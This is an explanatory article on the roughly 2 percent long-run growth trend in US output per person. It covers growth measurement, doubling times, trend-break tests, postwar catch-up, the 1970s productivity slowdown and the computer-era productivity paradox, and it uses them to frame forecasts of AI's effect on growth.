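# The 2 Percent Growth Trend and AI: Economic Doubling Times from 1870 to 2026

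## Growth rates, doubling times and what the 2 percent refers to

Economic growth is the increase in the goods and services a country produces, adjusted for inflation. In the United States, output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, steadily enough on average that economists treat the rate as a trend. At that rate, output per person doubles every 35 years. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the old question of whether a new technology could permanently raise growth above the trend. Forecasts range from an extra 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points of growth a year, for a limited time, to growth of 30 percent a year, which would double an economy in under three years.

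These forecasts are hard to compare as they stand, because "growth" can mean growth in total output, output per person or output per hour, and the period can be a quarter, a decade or forever. The 2 percent is the average yearly growth of inflation-adjusted gross domestic product (GDP) per person in the United States. In *The Facts of Economic Growth*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2015) puts it at 2.03 percent for 1870 to 2007. By his figures, GDP per person rose from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, both in 2009 dollars. That is a nearly 17-fold rise, or slightly over four doublings in 144 years.

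### The four quantities

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all final goods and services that labour and capital produce within a country. Final goods exclude inputs such as the flour a baker buys to make bread, because the price of the bread already covers it. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American accounts, adds up all final spending to get GDP, and separately adds up all the income that people and firms earn from production. The two totals should be equal, but they differ a little because BEA estimates them from largely different data (Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf, 2024, *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components*).

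Real GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation. Rising prices can make current-dollar GDP grow much faster than real GDP. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports annual growth rates of 6.2 percent for current-dollar GDP and 4.3 percent for real GDP. From here on, GDP means real GDP, and GDP per person is real GDP divided by population.

Labour productivity is real output divided by hours worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the American figures every quarter. In BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the hours include those of employees, proprietors and unpaid family workers, but the headline series covers only the nonfarm business sector. The OECD (2021) instead divides all of GDP by hours worked in its productivity database. This difference in coverage matters when comparing productivity growth with the 2 percent trend. Jones found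 that output per hour in American private business grew by 2.5 percent a year from 1948 to 2013, faster than GDP per person. He notes that one reason is that the business figure excludes government, where productivity growth is zero largely by assumption. So productivity growth of 2.5 percent on the BLS measure does not by itself mean that living standards are growing faster than the trend.

An identity links these quantities:

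GDP = population × (hours worked ÷ population) × (GDP ÷ hours worked)

When quantities multiply, their growth rates approximately add, which gives:

GDP growth ≈ population growth + growth in hours per person + growth in output per hour

The last two terms add up to the growth of GDP per person, and OECD's *GDP per capita and productivity growth* divides it in the same way. In the BLS release, for example, American nonfarm business output has grown by 2.7 percent a year since the end of 2019, with hours growing by 0.4 percent and output per hour by 2.3 percent. Adding growth rates is exact only when they are measured as changes in logarithms. The error disappears in rounding at rates this low, but 10 percent growth in hours and 20 percent growth in output per hour would raise output by 32 percent, not 30.

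If a country's population grows by 1 percent a year, hours worked per person stay the same, and output per hour grows by 2 percent a year, its GDP grows by about 3 percent and its GDP per person by 2 percent. If hours per person instead fell by half a percent a year, growth in GDP per person would slow to 1.5 percent, even with productivity growth unchanged.

Output per hour can rise because workers have more machines, buildings and software, or because they get more out of the same equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP), which the OECD calls multifactor productivity, is used to separate these two causes. The usual method starts from a production function, Q = A × f(L, K), in which output Q depends on labour L, capital K and a multiplier A, which represents TFP. The growth of A is the growth of output minus the growth of labour and capital, each weighted by its share of total cost.

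Suppose labour's share in the example country is 65 percent, close to the American average between 1948 and 2000, and its capital stock grows by 3 percent a year. Labour then contributes 0.65 × 1 = 0.65 points of growth and capital 0.35 × 3 = 1.05 points. Together they account for 1.7 of the 3 points of GDP growth, and TFP growth is the remaining 1.3. The same method splits the 2 percent growth in output per hour into 0.7 points from additional capital per hour (capital deepening) and 1.3 points from TFP.

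TFP is a residual, so it includes everything the other terms leave out: inventions, but also better management, workers moving to firms that use them better, and measurement error. The economist Moses Abramovitz called it a measure of our ignorance. Some of the growth in capital happens only because TFP rose, since people invest part of the additional output. Under a second convention, which Jones uses, that part is credited to TFP as well. In the example, this means dividing 1.3 by labour's share of 0.65, which gives 2.0, all of the growth in output per hour. Using this convention, he attributes 2.0 of the 2.5 points of American growth in output per hour since 1948 to TFP. An economist could therefore correctly report TFP growth of either 1.3 or 2.0 percent for the same economy, depending on the convention.

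### Doubling times

If a quantity grows at a steady rate g, after T years it has multiplied by (1 + g)^T. Setting this equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives the doubling time:

T = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g)

Dividing 70 by the growth rate in percent gives the approximate doubling time. eCampusOntario's *The Rule of 70* derives this shortcut from two approximations, that ln(1 + g) is close to g for small g and that ln 2 is about 0.7. The shortcut is almost exact at 2 percent but becomes less accurate at high rates.

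| Growth a year | Doubling time in years | Rule of 70 | Size after 35 years (start = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 69.7 | 70 | 1.4 |
| 2% | 35.0 | 35 | 2.0 |
| 3% | 23.4 | 23.3 | 2.8 |
| 3.5% | 20.1 | 20 | 3.3 |
| 5% | 14.2 | 14 | 5.5 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 7 | 28 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 2.3 | about 9,700 |

The last column shows why small differences in growth rates matter so much over a working life. Economists usually plot long-run output on a ratio scale, where each step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by the same factor. Steady growth appears as a straight line on this scale, as CORE Econ's *Uneven development on a global scale* explains, and readers can count the doublings directly.

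An economy's total GDP, GDP per person and population can have different doubling times. In the example country, total GDP grows by 3 percent a year and doubles in 23 years, GDP per person grows by 2 percent and doubles in 35, and population doubles in 70. In Jones's figures for Western Europe and the United States combined, GDP per person grew by 1.94 percent a year from 1900 to 2006 and population by 0.76 percent, so total output doubled about every 26 years and output per person about every 36. A claim that "the economy doubles every 20 or 25 years" is therefore usually about total GDP, and it is compatible with a 2 percent trend in GDP per person. In a country whose population has stopped growing, total GDP and GDP per person have the same doubling time.

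### Level effects and growth effects

A new technology can raise output once, which economists call a level effect, or raise the rate at which output keeps growing, which they call a growth effect. The distinction goes back to the growth model that Robert Solow published in 1956. In his model, a country that permanently raises the share of income it invests will have higher output than it otherwise would, but it grows faster only for a while. Each additional machine adds less output than the one before, and eventually the additional investment only maintains the larger capital stock.

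A recent forecast for AI has much the same form. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, written for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, Arnon (2025) estimates that AI will make American GDP 1.5 percent higher by 2035 than it would have been without AI. Spread over ten years, that gain adds about 0.15 percentage points to annual growth. If the gain then stops, growth returns to its previous rate. Output stays 1.5 percent higher permanently, but an economy with a 2 percent trend reaches each later level of income only about nine months earlier.

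Now suppose the extra 0.15 percentage points of growth are permanent. After ten years output is again 1.5 percent higher, and the growth figures for that decade are the same in both cases. The gain reaches nearly 8 percent after fifty years and about 16 percent after a hundred. The doubling time falls from 35 years to 32.6. Distinguishing the two cases requires either a much longer record or a theory of why the boost should last.

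Arnon projects mostly a level effect, with a small lasting effect on growth. In his projection, the yearly boost to growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then fades as firms run out of profitable new uses, though the total gain still rises to nearly 3 percent by 2055. A lasting boost of slightly under 0.04 points remains because the industries that use AI most already have faster productivity growth and come to make up a larger share of the economy. His model leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of innovation, which is where forecasters who expect a large growth effect think it will come from.

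### Quarterly rates, annual rates and revisions

American statisticians state quarterly growth as an annual rate, which is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace continued for a year. The formula is (this quarter ÷ last quarter)^4 − 1. In BEA's worked example, GDP rose from $10,493.1 billion in the third quarter of 2003 to $10,597.1 billion in the fourth, an increase of 1.0 percent over the quarter, or 4.0 percent at an annual rate. Britain and most other countries do not annualise, so 0.5 percent in a British release and 2 percent in an American one mean the same growth, as Financial Advisor's *No, GDP Isn't Really Going to Shrink 30%* points out.

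Growth can also be measured by comparing a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. DevelopmentAid's *OECD GDP growth edges up to 0.5% in the second quarter* (2026) reports that GDP in the OECD countries grew 0.5 percent over the quarter, which is about 2 percent annualised, and 2.3 percent over the year. "Growth in 2026" can mean either the change from the last quarter of 2025 to the last quarter of 2026 or the change from the 2025 average to the 2026 average, and BEA warns that readers confuse the two.

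Annualising makes quarterly growth figures more volatile because it magnifies every temporary movement about fourfold. In an economy with a steady trend of 0.5 percent a quarter, firms might bring some production forward, lifting output half a percent above its normal path in one quarter before it returns to that path in the next. The reported annual rates would be 4.1 percent and then zero, though the trend stayed at 2 percent. Actual figures show similar swings. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, charts American growth at 0.1 percent in the first quarter of 2025, 4 percent in the second and 0.2 percent in the fourth. Productivity growth also varies with the measure used. In the third quarter of 2026, productivity grew at an annualised rate of 4.9 percent, but by only 2.4 percent from a year earlier.

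BEA also revises its figures after publication. It releases a first estimate about one month after a quarter ends, a second after two months and a third after three, then revises them again in yearly updates and in a larger overhaul about every five years. For the early estimates, BEA has only partial data and fills the gaps by projecting past trends until fuller surveys and tax records arrive. The overhauls also introduce new definitions and methods. In August 2026, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 1.5 percent, and by November BEA had raised the estimate to 2.2 percent. BEA also raised its estimate of third-quarter growth from an initial 3.4 percent to 4.3 percent.

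Revisions of this size are common. For 1999 to 2022, Fixler and colleagues found that the first estimate of real quarterly growth differed from the latest one by an average of 1.2 percentage points, up or down. The third estimate was barely closer. The 1.2-point average gap is eight times the 0.15 points a year in the AI example, so nobody could see such a boost in a single quarter. Long averages are far more reliable, because the upward and downward revisions to the first estimates almost cancelled out over the period, and an error of 1.2 points in one quarter shifts a ten-year average by only 0.03 points.

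### The frontier and catching up

The 2 percent describes growth in a frontier economy, meaning one at the leading edge of technology, and for the past century economists have usually used the United States to represent the frontier. A country behind the frontier can grow faster for two reasons. It can adopt methods that others have already invented and tested, which is usually cheaper than inventing them. And where capital is scarce, an additional machine or road tends to add more to output than it would where there are already many. In Solow's model, countries with the same technology, saving rate and population growth end up at the same level of income, whatever their starting points.

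Catch-up growth slows as the gap with the frontier closes. If a country starts with a quarter of the frontier's income and grows by 5 percent a year while the frontier grows by 2 percent, it catches up after about 48 years and then has nothing left to copy. West Germany after the Second World War is the standard example. According to *Using the Solow Growth Model*, its rapid recovery was over by 1980, and its income per head then grew at the American rate. Catch-up growth is therefore a very large level effect spread over decades.

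Catch-up growth can be very fast while it lasts. Marginal Revolution University's *The Rule of 70* gives the example of China, where GDP per person doubled five times in 35 years, becoming 32 times larger, while in a typical rich country growing at 2 percent it doubled once. But a low starting point does not guarantee fast growth. The textbook chapter *Growth Models with Exogenous Saving Rates (the Solow–Swan Model)* compares growth in GDP per person between 1960 and 2000. Nine East Asian economies averaged 4.9 percent a year and invested a quarter of their GDP. Thirty-eight countries in sub-Saharan Africa averaged 0.6 percent and invested a tenth, although they had at least as much to copy from richer countries.

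## 1870 to 1973: the American trend and the European catch-up

The 17-fold rise in American GDP per person since 1870 is calculated from two sets of figures. Jones uses BEA's official accounts from 1929 onward and, for earlier years, the estimates of Angus Maddison, an economic historian who reconstructed past output for much of the world. He splices the two by rescaling the older series to meet the newer one where they join, which keeps the older growth rates but changes the older levels.

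Nobody compiled national accounts in 1870, so the early figures are reconstructed from surviving records. Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat (2014), in *Productivity trends from 1890 to 2012 in advanced countries*, assembled a database of 13 countries, partly from Maddison's work and its continuation, the Maddison Project. They warn that many of the data, even recent ones, are uncertain, and that figures for the world wars and the years just after may be unreliable. They still consider the orders of magnitude fairly reliable. The series for Germany, France and Italy require an additional assumption, because those countries' borders changed and each series has to cover the same territory throughout.

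A bias that runs through the whole record is harder to detect. According to the textbook chapter *The Reality of Economic Growth*, many economists believe that official figures understate growth by about 1 percentage point a year, largely because statisticians have trouble valuing new goods. A bicycle cost an average worker 260 hours of pay in 1895 and about 7 in 1997, but an antibiotic was not available at any price in 1895. On this view, American output per worker has grown by 2 to 2.5 percent a year since 1870, rather than the measured 1.5 percent. If the bias were constant, growth would be just as steady, but the 2 percent trend would describe only measured output.

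### American growth by period

Jones's growth rates for shorter periods give the sequence in the table below. The last column compares GDP per person at the end of each period with the level it would have reached by growing at a constant rate from its 1870 value to its 2007 value.

| Period | Growth a year | Doubling time in years | GDP per person against the line at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
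| 1870–1900 | 1.7% | 41 | 9% below |
| 1900–1929 | 1.8% | 39 | 14% below |
| 1929–1939 | about 0 | none | about 30% below |
| 1939–1950 | about 4.5% | 16 | 7% below |
| 1950–1973 | 2.5% | 28 | 3% above |

None of these periods had growth of 2 percent. The long-run average combines six decades of slightly slower growth, a decade of little net growth, a very fast recovery and war boom, and then almost 25 years of growth above the trend. The table omits the worst year, 1933, when GDP per person was more than a third below the trend line after falling by nearly 20 percent in four years.

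Before 1950, departures of more than 4 percent from the American economy's trend were not rare, at least when the trend is a single line drawn from 1870. This contradicts a common belief cited in an unsigned note, *The 2% per capita growth rule*. Jones is more careful in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002), where he writes that a constant trend fits reasonably well but "is only an approximation".

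He finds it striking that the Depression was temporary. By 1939 GDP per person was passing its 1929 peak, and a decade later growth was again steady. On a ratio scale, most other recessions are barely visible.

### A forecast from 1929

The best-known evidence for a steady trend comes from Jones (1995), *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*. He imagined an economist in 1929 who has GDP figures back to 1880, fits a straight line to the logarithm of American GDP per person, and extends it to 1987. Jones credits the idea to David Weil, who credits Lawrence Summers.

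The forecast for 1987 was about 5 percent too high. That error equals less than three years of growth, over a 58-year span that included the Depression and the Second World War. Growth averaged 1.81 percent a year from 1880 to 1929 and 1.75 percent from 1929 to 1987. This is a demanding test, because if growth after 1929 had been half a percentage point faster than before, the forecast would have been about a quarter below actual output.

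Jones used the result to argue against theories in which a lasting rise in factors such as research or investment permanently raises the growth rate. Many of these factors had risen without an increase in the growth rate.

He also ran formal tests, but these are weaker evidence than the chart. Average growth was only 0.1 percentage points higher in 1950 to 1987 than in 1880 to 1929, but yearly growth varies so much that the 95 percent confidence interval for this difference runs from −1.69 to +1.88 points. The data were therefore consistent with both no change and a doubling of the growth rate.

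The 5 percent error also depends on the data. The figures Jones used in 1995 came from Maddison, and the growth rates he reports imply an average of about 1.5 percent a year from 1929 to 1950. In the series he used in 2015, which uses BEA figures from 1929 on, growth over the same period was about 2.4 percent a year. BEA's newer method, which updates the price weights every year, may explain part of the gap.

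This difference changes the result. In the later series, growth averaged 1.76 percent from 1870 to 1929. Extending that rate from 1929 gives a forecast that is 26 percent too low in 1973 and 30 percent too low in 2007. Most of the shortfall had appeared by 1973, because growth from then to 2007 averaged 1.93 percent, only slightly above the earlier rate. On these figures, the American record looks more like two straight lines than one, with a step up in the 1940s to a second line that is higher and slightly steeper.

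### End points and hindsight

The unsigned note raises two objections to the 2 percent trend. The first is that a line drawn between two points fits perfectly at both ends, so a steady average can hide large swings in between. The second is that economists chose the rule only after seeing the data. The note's author fitted lines to American GDP per person from 1947 up to various years and projected each one forward. The line fitted up to 1980 predicted an economy about a quarter larger than the actual one at the time of writing. The author suspects that economists invented the 2 percent rule around 1990, after about 15 years when growth happened to be near that rate.

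The choice of end year matters. Jones put growth in the 1950s and 1960s at 2.2 percent in his 2002 paper, but his later figure for 1950 to 1973, a period that ends just before a slowdown, is 2.5 percent. Extending the 2.5 percent rate from 1973 would have overestimated GDP per person in 2007 by about 21 percent.

The note's forecasts fail partly because they start in 1947, so the early ones take their slope mostly from the fast postwar decades. A longer record gives more stable answers. Using Jones's 2015 figures, an economist who averaged growth since 1870 would have found the following:

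| Year of the forecast | Average growth since 1870 | Error in the forecast for 2007 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1929 | 1.8% | 30% too low |
| 1950 | 1.9% | 12% too low |
| 1973 | 2.1% | 4% too high |

Hindsight helped economists settle on 2.0 percent rather than 1.8, a difference that compounds into a large gap in output over 78 years. But the long record would not have suggested growth of 1 percent or 3 percent at any of these dates. The evidence supports a trend of roughly 2 percent much better than it supports a fixed path that the economy always returns to.

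### Tests for breaks in the trend

Economists have used statistical tests to look for breaks in the trend. A typical test fits separate lines before and after each possible break date and checks whether the fit improves by more than chance would explain. The threshold for statistical significance has to be high because some date will look like a break in any irregular series.

The tests distinguish three cases. Under a constant trend, output may leave its trend line after a shock but later returns to it. A level shift moves the line up or down without changing its slope, which is a level effect. A slope shift changes the trend growth rate, which is a growth effect.

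For the United States, most of these tests find no change in the growth rate. Papell and Prodan (2014), in *Long run time series tests of constant steady-state growth*, used more than 139 years of data and found a constant trend only in the United States and Canada. Three other OECD countries had level shifts, and seven had slope shifts. Sobreira, Nunes and Rodrigues (2013), in *Characterizing economic growth paths based on new structural change tests*, also found no American break between 1870 and 2008. They warn, however, that failing to find a break does not prove there was none, which matters here because Jones's intervals are so wide.

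Kejriwal and Lopez (2010), in *Unit Roots, Level Shifts and Trend Breaks in Per Capita Output*, disagree in part. They found one shift in the level of American per capita output, around the Second World War, with no change in the growth rate. This fits the step up in BEA's figures in the 1940s, although Kejriwal and Lopez used Maddison's.

Elsewhere, growth mostly rose. In 1995, Dan Ben-David and David Papell tested 16 countries, allowing one break in each, and found that growth was usually faster after the break. In *Unit Roots, Postwar Slowdowns and Long-Run Growth* (1998), they and Robin Lumsdaine allowed two breaks, to separate any postwar slowdown from the effects of the wars. About half the countries slowed after their postwar break, but most still grew faster after the second break than before the first.

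A related dispute is whether output returns to its trend line after a shock. Suppose a recession reduces a country's output by 5 percent. If output returns to the trend line, the country will grow faster than usual until it has made up the loss. If output instead follows what statisticians call a unit root process, growth resumes at its usual rate from the lower level, and the loss is permanent. In the second case, 2 percent is the average growth rate, but output has no trend line to return to.

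Ben-David and Papell rejected the unit-root hypothesis, under which shocks to output are permanent, for 12 of 16 countries, but Kejriwal and Lopez could not reject it for any of 19. Kejriwal and Lopez argue that the older tests were biased because they allowed for breaks only under the hypothesis that output returns to a trend. Such tests could mistake an economy with permanent shocks and a break for one that follows a broken trend line. The American recovery from the Depression is the most striking case of a return to trend, but it is only one episode, and a war followed it.

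### Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan

Before the First World War, the United States was catching up with Britain and Australia, which had the highest productivity. Bergeaud and colleagues estimate that British output per hour was growing by about 0.75 percent a year, a rate at which it takes more than 90 years to double. Output per hour grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the United States and the countries that now form the euro area, and by about 2.5 percent in Japan, which was far behind. By this measure, productivity at the frontier was growing by less than 2 percent a year in 1900.

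The same database shows "one big wave" of productivity growth, which its compilers link to inventions of the late 19th century, including electricity, the internal combustion engine and modern chemistry. The wave reached the United States in the 1930s and 1940s, with output per hour growing by around 5 percent a year after 1933. It reached Europe and Japan after 1945.

Engineers had a practical dynamo in 1867, but even in the United States, which went first, factories began converting to electricity on a large scale only after about 1914. Owners waited for their steam equipment to wear out, and the full gain required new buildings laid out around electric motors.

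War widened the productivity gap with the United States that Europe and Japan later closed. Productivity fell sharply in countries where the Second World War was fought and rose in those it did not reach. After 1945 the damaged economies therefore had both conditions for fast catch-up growth: a backlog of American methods to copy and a shortage of capital.

Jones's 1995 paper shows the resulting pattern. For each country, the table gives the difference between average growth in 1950–87 and in 1900–29, and the direction of growth within the postwar period. The last column gives Sobreira and colleagues' conclusion about the whole record from 1870 to 2008.

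| Country | Postwar growth minus pre-1929 growth, in points | Change in growth per decade, 1950–88, in points | Verdict on the trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | +1.6 | 0.0 | slope shift |
| France | +1.5 | −0.9 | level shift |
| Germany | +2.2 | −1.5 | constant trend |
| Italy | +2.2 | −0.95 | level shift |
| Japan | +4.0 | −1.8 | level shift |

The American difference, measured from 1880, was 0.1 percentage points. In France, Germany, Italy and Japan, growth jumped after the war and then declined decade by decade, as catch-up growth should, though the French difference is not statistically significant. British growth also rose after the war but showed no downward trend afterward.

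Sobreira and colleagues found two breaks in Germany's "constant trend," in 1944 and 1965, but the trend line after the second break continues the line before the first. German output collapsed, grew very fast for two decades, and then rejoined its old path. In France, Italy and Japan, growth also returned to its earlier rate, but output did not return to its earlier trend line.

Japan had the most extreme catch-up. Kejriwal and Lopez estimate that its GDP per person grew by 7.64 percent a year between the Second World War and 1973, doubling about every nine years. Their figures imply a prewar rate of about 1.7 percent, or a doubling every 40 years. Growth at 7.64 percent from 1950 to 1973 would have made Japanese GDP per person 5.4 times as large, while American GDP per person became about 1.8 times as large.

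France's catch-up was slower. Ben-David, Lumsdaine and Papell, cited by Kejriwal and Lopez, estimate that French growth was 1.29 percent a year up to 1939, 3.49 percent from 1940 to 1974 and 1.86 percent afterward. The doubling time fell from 54 years to 20 and then rose to 38. Kejriwal and Lopez, who use a single break in 1945, estimate growth of only 0.42 percent a year before the break and 2.96 percent after it. Their first period ends with the economy in ruins, so the end-point problem is much worse for France than for the United States.

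That problem also affects the claim that growth in these countries rose permanently. Among countries whose growth rate changed, Kejriwal and Lopez found that the rate in the last period was on average about three times the rate in the first. Where the first period ends in a war, part of that increase results from the end date. But Papell and Prodan report that transitional growth does not explain their results, which suggests that some countries did move to a faster long-run rate.

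By the 1990s, output per hour in the euro area had roughly caught up with the American level, according to Bergeaud and colleagues, while Britain and Japan were still behind. Most of Japan's fast growth had ended by 1973. After that, its GDP per person grew by 2.76 percent a year, and its doubling time rose from nine years to 25.

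## 1973 to 2004: the first slowdown and the computer revival

American labour productivity grew by 2.9 percent a year from 1948 to 1973, but by only 1.1 percent a year from then to the mid-1990s. The doubling time of output per hour rose from 24 years to 63. TFP growth fell from 1.9 percent to 0.2 percent a year, according to BLS figures cited in *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett 1998). Slower TFP growth accounted for nearly all of the 1.8-point fall in labour productivity growth. Equipment per worker kept growing almost as fast as before, but output now grew only slightly faster than inputs.

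GDP per person slowed much less than productivity. On Jones's figures, it grew by 2.5 percent a year from 1950 to 1973 and by 1.93 percent from 1973 to 2007. The later period includes the revival that began around 1995, and hours worked per person rose as more women took paid jobs. A country can therefore keep GDP per person growing at close to 2 percent a year through a severe productivity slowdown, at least while hours worked per person keep rising.

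Most other industrial economies slowed too. Growth in GDP per person fell from 7.64 to 2.76 percent a year in Japan and from 3.49 to 1.86 percent in France, by the estimates given earlier.

The slowdown may have begun before 1973, the usual starting date. In *The Recent Productivity Slowdown*, Nordhaus (1972) tried to explain why growth in output per hour had already fallen from 3.11 percent a year in 1948–55 to 2.51 percent in 1955–65 and 1.88 percent in 1965–71. The economic historian Paul David puts the break at 1966. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) estimates that TFP grew by about 1.4 percent a year from 1890 to 1966 and by 0.04 percent a year from 1966 to 1989, after adjusting for improvements in the quality of labour and capital.

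### Explanations for the slowdown

Oil prices were an obvious possible cause of the slowdown because they roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74 and rose steeply again in 1979. Nordhaus's *Retrospective on the 1970s Productivity Slowdown* (2004) compared productivity growth before and after 1973 industry by industry. The industries hit by the energy crises, including pipelines, oil extraction, utilities, motor vehicles and air transport, accounted for about two-thirds of the slowdown, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *The Productivity Slowdown of the 1970s* (2005). Many of these industries also had large falls in output growth, which can slow productivity growth even when technology is no worse. A pipeline carrying less oil, for example, needs almost the same crew, so its output per hour worked falls.

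Nordhaus also concluded that the slowdown was real, because it still appeared in the data after thirty years of revisions. A slowdown that began in the early 1900s was larger.

Oil cannot easily explain the timing of the slowdown. Productivity growth was already falling before 1973, and it did not recover when oil became cheap again in the mid-1980s. By David's figures, output per hour grew by 0.83 percent a year from 1988 to 1996, half a percentage point less than from 1972 to 1988. Nordhaus treats the later weakness as aftershocks that took two decades to fade, but the industry figures show only where growth slowed, not why the effect lasted so long.

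The end of catch-up growth explains much of the slowdown in Western Europe and Japan, but not the slowdown in the United States, which was the country they were catching up to.

A third possibility was that the late 19th-century inventions behind the mid-century productivity wave had already delivered most of their gains, and no later technology had yet replaced them. The economist Zvi Griliches, whom Triplett quotes, thought the real puzzle was what was happening to science and inventiveness, not to computers. This explanation fits the long record fairly well, but it is hard to test because the main evidence that useful inventions had become scarcer was the same fall in TFP growth it was meant to explain.

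Mismeasurement could explain the slowdown only if, after 1973, it understated annual growth by almost 2 percentage points more than before. Statisticians measure services badly, and services were becoming a larger share of the economy, but Triplett points out that this shift was gradual while the slowdown was abrupt. He thinks mismeasurement made the slowdown look larger than it was, but by too little to explain it.

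### Solow's remark and the productivity paradox

In July 1987 Robert Solow reviewed *Manufacturing Matters*, a book on American industry by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman, for the *New York Times Book Review*. Cohen and Zysman argued that programmable automation was a revolution in manufacturing, but added that they did not need to show a break in productivity growth. In his review, *We'd Better Watch Out*, Solow (1987) called this a cop-out and wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Everyone felt they had lived through a technological revolution, he wrote, yet productivity growth had slowed everywhere, even in Japan.

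This became known as the productivity paradox, or the Solow paradox. It combines two easily confused questions: why computers had not added more to growth, and why growth had fallen.

The simplest answer to the question about computers is that there were not enough of them. Growth accounting, the same share-weighted calculation that yields TFP, shows how little they could add. David reports estimates by the economist Daniel Sichel for 1987 to 1993:

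| Input | Share of income | Growth a year | Contribution to output growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer hardware | 0.9% | 17% | 0.15 points |
| Software | 0.7% | 15% | 0.11 points |

The total is about a quarter of a point a year. Triplett gives a similar figure, around 0.2 points, for computer equipment, which made up 2 percent or less of the capital stock. Even if computers earned much higher returns than other equipment, their contribution would rise only to 0.3 or 0.4 points.

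This calculation shows convincingly that there was no reason to expect a large boost from computers in the 1980s but, as David objects, it doesn't explain the collapse of TFP growth. It also measures only the effect of having more computers. If computers made whole organisations work better, that gain would appear in TFP.

Another answer is that the benefits existed but the statistics missed them. Banks and insurers, whose output is notoriously hard to define, bought many computers. Triplett gives the example of an American toy company that once manufactured at home. Computers and cheap communications let it hire Asian factories, ship directly from them to American shops and handle its billing offshore. Its profits rose, but only its head office remained in the United States, and statisticians had no good measure of a head office's output.

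Some economists thought computers were less useful than their buyers believed. Triplett cites a report that companies abandoned 42 percent of their information technology projects before completion, and he suspects that the time users spent learning new software cost more than the software did. He leaves the question open, partly because this explanation would mean that firms kept making the same mistake for years.

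### The comparison with factory electrification

David offered the most influential answer in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Using the electric motor as his example, he argued that a general-purpose technology raises productivity only after firms have reorganised around it, which can take decades. A general-purpose technology is one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions.

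Edison's first central power stations opened in 1882. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) reports from David's article that in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories, and only 3 percent of homes had electric light. Steam engines still provided about 80 percent of factory power, according to Devine (1983). David noted that as much time had passed between the invention of the light bulb and 1900 as between the first microprocessors and his own article.

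In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The first owners to electrify mostly kept the shafts and turned them with electric motors, often one for each group of machines. This "group drive" changed little else in the factory. The larger gains came with "unit drive," which gave each machine its own motor. Without heavy shafts to support, factories could be light, single-storey buildings. Engineers could arrange the machines in the order of the work, and a repair in one section no longer stopped the whole plant.

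David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929. They also report that TFP growth in American manufacturing, which had been under 1 percent a year for about three decades, exceeded 5 percent a year in the 1920s. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Over the decade, TFP rose by 76 percent in manufacturing but by only about 22 percent in the private economy as a whole.

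The rising price of labour was another common cause, alongside electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to use labour more carefully. David and Wright argue that the surge required both electrification and costlier labour, so the 1920s do not show what electrification would have done alone.

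Triplett rejected the comparison between computers and electricity because their prices followed different paths. Computing power in 1998 cost less than one two-thousandth of what it had cost some 45 years earlier, while electricity did not begin to get cheaper until its fourth decade. Old steam and water-powered machinery therefore stayed competitive for a long time, but mechanical calculators soon disappeared. He argued that firms had computerised their most valuable calculations first, so the remaining uses were worth less.

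His objection is strong against the idea that firms were waiting for old equipment to wear out, but weaker against the idea that they had to redesign their work, because cheap computers do not lower the cost of reorganising. David could use the comparison to say that a revival was likely, but not whether it would take five years or thirty.

### The revival and its sources

The revival came about five years after his article. *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2008) puts growth in output per hour at about 1.5 percent a year in 1973–95, 2.7 percent in 1995–2000 and 2.5 percent in 2000–2006. At 2.7 percent, output per hour doubles in 26 years, nearly as fast as before 1973.

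Growth accounting separates two ways information technology (IT) contributes to productivity growth. Making computers and chips raises TFP because those industries produce far more computing power from the same inputs each year. Using them raises output per hour through capital deepening, as the equipment gets cheaper and firms in every industry buy more of it. Of the 1.2-point acceleration after 1995, using IT accounted for about 0.6 points and making it for about 0.3. Most of the rest came from faster TFP growth in other industries.

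After 2000, the contributions from making and using IT both fell, yet productivity growth stayed high because other sources contributed more. Firms may have been benefiting from reorganising around computers they had bought in the 1990s, as David's account would predict. But growth accounting cannot confirm this, because the gain appears as unexplained TFP.

Sceptics thought the revival was narrower than it looked. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argued in 2000 that most of it came from the business cycle and from the manufacture of computers and other durable goods. *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, a 2014 paper by Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, gave the sceptics some support. It found little sign that American manufacturing industries that used IT heavily had faster productivity growth after the late 1990s. Where output per hour did rise faster, output was falling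 and employment was falling more. This is evidence against a broad transformation of manufacturing, but it does not cover retail, wholesale trade and finance, where much of the gain outside the IT industry occurred.

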